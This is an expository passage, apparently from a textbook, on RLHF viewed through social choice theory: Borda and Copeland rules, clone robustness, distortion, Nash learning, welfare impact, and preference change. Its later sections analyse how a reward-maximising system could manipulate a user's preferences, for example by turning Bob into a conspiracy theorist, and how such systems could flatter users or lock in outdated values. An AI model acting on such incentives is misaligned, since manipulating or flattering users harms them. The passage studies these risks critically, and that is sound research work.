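Recent work restores the later steps. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) models a customer conversation in which the reward can depend on an outcome such as a purchase or a solved problem. *PARL-MT* (2025) treats a series of function calls as an MDP with step rewards and a discount factor. In *DRIFT* (2026), a model gets several attempts at a problem and is told to try again after each wrong one. All three include the full history in the state, so the Markov property holds automatically, much as it did in the bread and milk example once the state included a record of past deliveries.

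Annotators can also judge something longer than a single response. *InterMT* (2025) compares two ways to model human preferences, one over the next response given the conversation so far and the other over whole conversations. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole trajectories of a coding agent, using unit tests to pick the winner. Its comparisons cover sequences of actions but involve no disagreement among annotators, since a program either passes the tests or fails them.

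### The voting rule inside the fit

To isolate the voting rule, suppose that developers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt and can give each response any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the fitted reward then ranks responses by Borda score. Here, a response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

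The proof is short. Let q(z) be the probability of drawing z as the rival. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can improve the fit, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

Σ q(z) × P(y beats z) = Σ q(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z)),

with both sums over all z. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher reward.

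Now suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and each annotator always chooses the response they rank higher. The last column gives the fitted rewards, with A's set to 0.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

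A wins a majority against each rival, yet B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the actual rate is 40%. One reward per response cannot reproduce all three win rates, and B's unanimous victory over C raises its reward. If the original model gives each response equally often, the second stage of training raises B's frequency to 51% with λ = 1 and to about 95% with λ = 0.1, even though the gap in reward is small.

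B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability, and they mention the classic criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The choice of rule easily goes unnoticed, which is harder to defend. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers try to remove noise by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. That step switches the rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts majority victories, and A then wins.

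### Copies of the same answer

B wins only because C is in the pool. Without C, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The number of versions of each answer also affects which one wins. Language models often produce answers that differ only in wording, so suppose the pool contains four such versions of B. Each beats A 40% of the time, always beats C, and wins half its comparisons with the other three versions, for a score of (0.4 + 1 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.58. A still scores 0.6, so it now gets the highest reward, although no annotator has changed their mind.

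In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if the effect of adding a response on the rewards shrinks to zero as that response gets closer to an existing one. They prove that the standard fit, with the usual term that keeps rewards from growing too large, is not robust in this sense. They instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Near-copies then split a weight between them, as the two buttons did in the vote on policies. If the four versions of B together weigh as much as A or C, B returns to first place. They also prove that the weighted fit is robust if people's rewards change smoothly between similar responses.

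Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The researchers built this example to show the problem, and they say it isn't evidence of how often copies cause trouble in practice. The weights depend on a measure of distance between texts, so someone still has to decide which answers count as the same.

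### Reward models that are too simple

Borda never ranks a response above one that everybody prefers to it. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with only one annotator.

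For example, suppose each response has two features, with values (1, 0) for a, (0, 0) for b and (−0.1, 0.1) for c. The annotator's own reward is half the first feature plus the second, so a is worth 0.5, c is worth 0.05 and b is worth 0. Suppose also that the squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, and a large weight on the first feature fits both better. The features of b and c differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. The best weights are about 0.998 and 0.06, which give c a reward of about −0.09. The fitted reward therefore ranks c below b, although the only annotator prefers c.

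With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit. When people disagree about a comparison, a large reward gap fits half of the labels very badly, so their disagreement keeps the weights small.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with richer reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given suitable limits on the parameters. Three annotators and two features are enough for the failure to occur. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed size.

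Changing the data works better, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum reward then respects every unanimous preference, as long as at least two annotators have different priorities. With such data, how badly a reward fits an annotator depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the annotator's. If the reward violated a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards that preference would reduce the angle to every annotator's weights, so it could not have been the best fit. Hollender and Kraiczy also give a counterexample showing that the result can fail when the lengths differ, even if the directions are evenly spread.

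Developers can equalise lengths by rescaling, but spreading the directions evenly may require new comparisons. Even then, the fitted reward can go against a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that going against such a majority is always bad. A rule that must follow the majority switches completely from one view to the other when support passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

They suggest applying the same analysis to written principles instead of people, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters. Three principles often agree unanimously, which thousands of annotators rarely do, so the axiom is more relevant to principles.

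### How much welfare can pooled choices lose?

Pooled choices also omit information that a utilitarian would need. Someone who prefers a response by 10 units of reward picks it more than 99.99% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 100 units picks it hardly more often. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with two annotators and two responses, any method of estimating their average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the annotators.

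Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss for utilities between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds, in the worst case. People choose by the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by β, which measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

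(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6, at which a person comparing the best possible response with the worst chooses the worst 1% of the time. With this β, the bound is about 2.34.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 4.6, people in the first group pick the special response over another 99% of the time, and people in the second group do so 39% of the time. Overall, each response wins half of its comparisons with any other, so no method can tell from the data which one is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.19, about 2.3 times the others' average of 0.08.

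For RLHF without a penalty for drift, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6, and that for large β it is at least about β. The penalty can make the distortion much larger. Suppose 96% of annotators value response Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons are against Z. X wins 4.6% of its comparisons with Z and Y wins 4.9%, because the minority's strong support for Y outweighs the majority's mild preference for X. Y therefore gets a slightly higher reward than X. If the original model almost never gives Z, and the penalty keeps it that way, training mainly shifts probability from X to Y, even though Y's average utility is 0.04 and X's is 0.21.

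In examples of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, the loss has no upper bound. But the exponential result relies on people comparing responses from a different distribution than the model's own. When the distributions are the same, Gölz and colleagues know of no example where the loss exceeds about β, but they leave open whether one exists.

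Collecting slightly more data from each person would also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and the proportion of each. A designer could then maximise any welfare formula, including one that protects the worst-off.

### Learning without a reward

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single reward with a game between two policies and uses the win rates directly as payoffs. Each policy gives a response, and the first policy's score is how often people prefer its response minus how often they prefer the other. Training searches for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Because the game is symmetric, that policy wins at least half the time against any other.

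With the 60% and 40% groups, this policy always gives A. If majorities form a cycle, as with Ana, Ben and Cara's rankings of three policies, it gives each option a third of the time. For a single prompt and without a penalty for drift, the policy matches the result of a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion, the bound of 2.34 at β = 4.6. The argument takes two steps. First, the Nash policy at least breaks even with the policy that has the highest average utility. Second, the curve σ lies between straight lines, so the Nash policy's win rate is at most

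½ + (β/4) × U(Nash) − (σ(β) − ½) × U(best),

where U is average utility. Since the win rate is at least ½, U(best) / U(Nash) can't exceed (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½), which is another way to write the bound. It holds for any original model and however the developers choose the comparisons. With a penalty for drift, it compares the Nash policy with the best policy that has drifted no further.

The guarantee weakens as β grows, because the noise in people's choices reflects how strongly they feel. Suppose the 60% group values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% group values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. At β = 4.6, the 60% group picks A over B only 61% of the time, so B wins overall and Nash learning selects B. If people always chose what they prefer, Nash learning would select A, even though A's average utility is 0.6 and B's is 0.94. RLHF would select B in both cases. Nash learning is therefore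 better than RLHF in the worst case, but not in every case. The guarantee covers only average utility, so it doesn't protect minorities. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

### Counting impacts on people

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a paper from August 2026, describe a system by what its choices do to each person. They assume that the system chooses between two options at a time and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The impact of the system is a list with one number per feature. Each number is the average, over all the choices the system faces, of

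(difference between the options in that feature) × (probability of picking the first option − ½).

A person's welfare, measured relative to what they would get from a system that tosses coins, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight for it. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact, and the possible impacts form a convex solid with flat sides, like the occupancy polytope. This makes finding the system with the highest total welfare a linear optimisation problem.

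Suppose an assistant repeatedly chooses between a formal and an informal tone. Ana gains 4 from a formal tone, and Ben and Cara each lose 1.

| System | Chance of a formal tone | Ana | Ben and Cara, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| RLHF | 1/3 | −0.67 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Highest total with nobody below −0.25 | 3/4 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The second row follows from their result about RLHF. If the training questions resemble the questions the system later faces, the system has the same impact as one that picks a random annotator for each question and decides as that person would. This follows from the condition used to prove the Borda result, that the best fit reproduces the annotators' average choices. The result applies to a system that chooses with the fitted probabilities. A system that always chose the option with the higher reward would never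 use a formal tone, and Ana's welfare would fall to −2.

When annotators choose consistently, nobody gains by lying in this model, because a false label only shifts the result of one question towards the option the annotator dislikes. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that annotators gain by exaggerating, but they studied how a system learns from limited, noisy labels, a stage this model leaves out. Here too, removing the incentive to lie can reduce welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that selecting a person at random can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal and a large majority mildly disagrees, as with Ana.

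The third row sets a floor for harm. This works like giving extra weight to the people the floor protects, so Ben and Cara in effect count double here.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the model on real choices in four areas. The table shows how much of the highest total welfare is lost when a random person decides, and the average size of the majority's lead.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
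|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses of language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The analysis of language model responses, with 2,387 annotators, also compared individuals. RLHF, random selection, and even the system with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction.

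The accuracy of these figures depends on the estimates of each person's weights. For kidneys, the weighted sums predicted 88% of choices they had not been fitted to. For the self-driving car, they predicted only 60%, and their log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.005. Guessing 50% every time would give a lower log loss, 0.693, so the last row deserves little confidence.

### When annotators agree

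Defenders of RLHF can reply that annotators often agree, and Halpern and colleagues accept that RLHF has worked well on tasks where they do. If all annotators have the same rewards and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, fitting a sufficiently flexible reward model recovers those rewards. The fitted model then matches every win rate exactly, so it doesn't matter which responses people compare or how many copies of a response there are.

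The fitted reward can pick the same winner as the majority even when annotators don't all agree. If the group that ranks A, B, C makes up a share p of the annotators, A's Borda score is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A gets the highest reward once p exceeds two thirds. The experiments are consistent with this, since the welfare lost to random selection falls steadily as the majority's lead grows.

But people also have to agree on the trade-offs between features. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features count in a recipient's favour but differed in how much each one counts. Two people who both favour poorer and closer recipients may choose differently when one recipient is poorer and the other is closer. The food decisions still lost 31%, more than the language model responses, where people disagreed even about whether a feature made a response better or worse.

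The annotators also have to resemble the people who will use the system, because agreement within a small group of annotators is weak evidence of what a wider public prefers. Even when all the annotators agree, or there is only one, a reward model that is too simple can conflict with their preferences.

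## What if values change, or the system changes them?

Nearly every model so far assumes that people's preferences stay the same while the machine learns, combines and acts on them. The social MDP, for example, keeps everyone's utilities fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this to the origins of reinforcement learning, which assumed stable rewards, whereas human preferences drift.

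People's values may change on their own, as those of later generations do in historical discounting, or the machine may change them. The second case is harder because a machine rewarded for satisfying people can earn more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

### A junction that takes votes

Korecki and colleagues wanted a traffic light controller that could follow shifting priorities, and they let drivers vote on its goal. In their simulation, two one-way roads cross. Every five seconds, the controller chooses which road gets the green light, using data on how full each approach is.

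Cars emit most when they accelerate from a standstill, so a designer who cares about emissions might penalise every stop. A traffic-light controller trained with this penalty never changed the light. Cars on one road kept moving, while each car on the other stopped once and then waited forever. A waiting car cannot stop again, so it adds no further penalty, but changing the light would force moving cars to stop. A controller trained to minimise waiting time changed the light constantly, which kept waits close to zero but caused many stops.

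Each of the voting system's two trained networks estimates an action-value Q for keeping the light and another for changing it, and the softmax formula converts the two values into positive numbers that add up to 1. Drivers approaching the junction vote on whether the junction as a whole should aim for fewer stops or shorter waits. Under majority voting, the system uses only the winning goal's network, while under proportional voting it weights each network's numbers by its goal's share of the vote and adds them for each action.

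Suppose 60% of drivers vote for fewer stops. The stops network gives 0.52 to keeping the light and 0.48 to changing it, while the waiting network gives 0.10 and 0.90. Under majority voting, the light stays the same. Proportional voting gives 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.35 for keeping it and 0.65 for changing it, so the light changes.

Softmax does not remove the scale problem, because its output depends on the gap between the two Q values. A gap of 0.5 gives outputs of 0.62 and 0.38. If the designer measures waits in tenths of a second, the gap becomes 5 and the outputs become 0.99 and 0.01. The waiting network then has more influence, even though no driver has changed their vote.

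Korecki and colleagues simulated 100 hours at each of six traffic levels, from 17 cars to 64, with half the drivers preferring each goal. They show the results as charts, without a table. Speeds differed little between controllers.

| Controller | Stops | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on stops | Close to zero | Extremely long |
| Trained on waits | Many | Close to zero |
| Majority vote | In between | In between |
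| Proportional vote | In between | In between |

Proportional voting did better overall than majority voting at four traffic levels and equally well at a fifth. In the heaviest traffic, it had fewer stops but longer waits.

They also trained controllers on fixed combinations of the two goals. An equally weighted sum again led to almost no stops and very long waits. In light traffic, a product formula beat proportional voting on both measures. In heavy traffic, proportional voting did well on both, while each fixed formula did poorly on one. So a fixed formula can be the better choice if the designer happens to pick the right one.

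No driver in the simulation changes their mind, so the balance of votes shifts only as different cars approach the junction. Korecki and colleagues motivate the system with the example of drivers who start out caring about emissions, get stuck at the red light and switch to wanting shorter waits, but they leave such drivers to future work. If every simulated driver had voted for fewer stops, both voting rules would have kept the light red forever.

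The traffic light also affects who votes, since a red signal keeps drivers in the area where they can vote. A machine that can change people's preferences has much more control over its electorate than the light does.

### A reward function that the machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make the reward function part of what changes. Their dynamic reward MDP adds a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action can change θ as well as the state of the world, with probabilities

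T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each reward function can score every step, including those when the person is in a different cognitive state. For instance, Bob can have a view now about what the machine should do if he later becomes a different sort of person. The model doesn't specify which reward functions' scores should count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed him the theories and his natural self if it left him alone. Natural Bob rates being left alone 10 and being shown the theories −100. Conspiracist Bob rates being left alone −100 and being shown the theories 100.

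Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and the system acts twice. The table adds up the scores three ways: by his initial preferences, by his preferences at each step, and by his final preferences.

| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone twice | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Show, then leave alone | −90 | −200 | −90 |
| Leave alone, then show | −90 | −90 | 0 |
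| Show twice | −200 | 0 | 200 |

Initial preferences favour leaving Bob alone, and final preferences favour showing him conspiracy theories at every step. Current preferences also favour leaving him alone, but only because the example has just two steps. With a third step, leaving him alone would earn 30 and showing him the theories would earn 100 (−100 + 100 + 100).

A larger penalty only postpones the problem. If natural Bob assigned a reward of −1,000 to being shown the theories, converting him would yield a higher total reward from the 13th step instead of the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic models with two reward functions and an irreversible change. A machine that maximises current rewards and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average reward can be higher after it than without it.

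Short-sighted planning isn't safe either. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets more clicks today, without accounting for the loss of trust that follows. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends in two cases. In the first, Bob starts as his natural self and the period is long. The second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. The machine can motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it.

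| Objective | Which preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Show | Leave alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Show | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have by then without the machine | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
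| Myopic | Current ones, one step at a time | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD never give the machine a reason to influence either man. Using initial preferences still gives it one, even though changing Bob's preferences no longer changes how the machine scores its actions. The machine keeps Derek writing poetry however miserable he becomes, because he initially wanted to be a poet. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, it keeps him one, and it converts him again if he recovers.

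Under simplifying assumptions, several of these objectives resemble existing training methods. A recommender trained on clicks maximises real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. RLHF resembles the final objective if annotators judge a response when it may already have persuaded them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models flatter people.

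Showing that an incentive exists does not show how strong it is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested this by generating several responses to each prompt and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest. When the preference model was a standard one, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing from more responses did not substantially change the rate of answers that could disempower users. This suggests that the model neither strongly rewards such answers nor screens them out. The prompts were synthetic, so the rates may differ in real use.

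Developers can also influence annotators on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to get people to state their preferences the way the training method assumes they do, and found that changing the question improved the learned reward. These methods are meant to change only how people report what they want.

### Past and future selves as voters

Choosing among these objectives is like combining different people's preferences, except that the people are Bob's possible selves. Adding current rewards assumes that the selves' scores share a scale, just as adding Ana's and Ben's rewards did. It also has a problem that a fixed weighted sum over people does not.

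Suppose a person gives a reward of 5 to each step of being left alone and 0 to each step of being influenced. Influencing them creates a second self, who gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over two steps, both selves prefer to be left alone throughout. The first self scores that plan at 10 and the second at 50, while they score being influenced and then left alone at 5 and 45. But if the machine adds up the rewards given by whichever self is present at each step, leaving the person alone scores 5 + 5 = 10 and influencing them first scores 0 + 25 = 25. The machine therefore goes against the preference of both selves, because its first action creates a self who gives higher scores to everything.

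A fixed weighted sum avoids this by counting every self's utility at every step. In 2019, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. If natural Bob has weight w and conspiracist Bob has weight 1 − w, each step of leaving him alone scores 10w − 100(1 − w), and each step of showing him the theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w). The machine leaves him alone only if w is above about 0.65, so with equal weights it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

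As with Harsanyi's theorem, the weights need a separate justification. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at every decision, the plans can become inconsistent. The selves also have a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could increase his penalty until conversion is no longer worthwhile, conspiracist Bob could respond with a larger reward, and they could keep escalating indefinitely.

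### Help or stay out of the way?

Under ParetoUD, a policy qualifies only if every self the person could become likes it at least as much as inaction, and the machine picks a Pareto-optimal policy among those that qualify. This avoids comparing one self's scores with another's. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, but in other cases the rule allows some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think either is better than staying stuck, so the machine may encourage Taylor towards either.

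Diana's example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would welcome once she felt energetic. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but an objective that uses only the model's states, probabilities and rewards must lead to the same choice in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can restrict the machine to changes that every self accepts, but then it may do nothing. Or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, but they may get this wrong. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other change without a theory of when doing so is right.

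One objection is that a designer can put θ into the state and get back an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any chosen objective, provided the state records enough history, but it doesn't help with choosing the objective.

Another objection is that the machine should serve what Bob would want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. These preferences are a privileged objective, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn them. Existing methods infer rewards from choices, which also reflect moods, mistakes and false beliefs.

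A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that several of the objectives need a clear notion of inaction, but a recommender has to show something. Researchers have used a chronological feed, random recommendations or no platform as the neutral baseline, and the choice affects what counts as influence.

The failure of eight objectives on small examples doesn't prove that every objective fails. The comparison between Bob and Diana is stronger evidence, because treating them differently requires giving the machine information that the model leaves out.

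### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, supply some of that information. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and that influence on preferences is normal and unavoidable. Their model keeps track of people's beliefs as well as their preferences. The machine maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints on how it may change them:

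- Inner coherence: it should not set short-term wants against longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of the result afterwards.
- Bounded influence: preferences may not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity: errors in the beliefs that shape preferences should not grow.

When the machine is unsure what someone wants, it should also preserve their options.

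Epistemic integrity distinguishes the two otherwise identical cases because it rules out feeding Bob falsehoods but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. It doesn't help with Derek, who may have no false beliefs about poetry. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, because once converted, Bob would approve of his conversion.

Bounded influence has a loophole. At each step t, it requires

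distance(average θ_t under the policy, average θ_t under the baseline) ≤ δ.

Let natural Bob be 0 and conspiracist Bob be 1. With δ = 0.1, a policy can completely convert one person in ten and still pass, because the average moves by only 0.1. A limit on each individual's change would rule this out.

Kanwal and Tran report no experiment. Their framework makes the ethical choices explicit, but a designer still has to choose the limits, the distance measure and the baseline. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

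### Assistants that hold their users back

A machine that tries to follow its users faithfully can also slow down changes in their values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. V is a user's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the set of values that best suits current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the rules for each step are

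new M = M + λ(V − M),

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V).

The assistant updates its record at rate λ and pulls the user towards that record with strength α. The user learns from experience at rate w.

Suppose conditions change steadily by 0.01 per step and w is 0.1. These equations imply that users eventually trail E by a constant distance of

(0.01 / w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, the gap is 0.1. With α = 0.2 and a slow update rate of λ = 0.05, it grows to 0.5. If the assistant updates ten times faster, the gap is only 0.14. Tomašev and colleagues likewise find that assistants that don't adapt can lock in outdated values, and they recommend systems that do. They also describe a trust trap, in which people in the model use an assistant more when it matches their present values, so their values and the assistant's can stay close while both fall behind.

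Part of this result comes from how the model defines α. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", but in the equations it measures how hard the assistant pulls its user back towards the past. A faithful assistant that exerted no such pull would cause no delay. The model also treats E as the values that bring people the most utility, but these need not be morally right. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes a duty. If a society's norms were becoming crueller, an assistant that held its user back could do some good.
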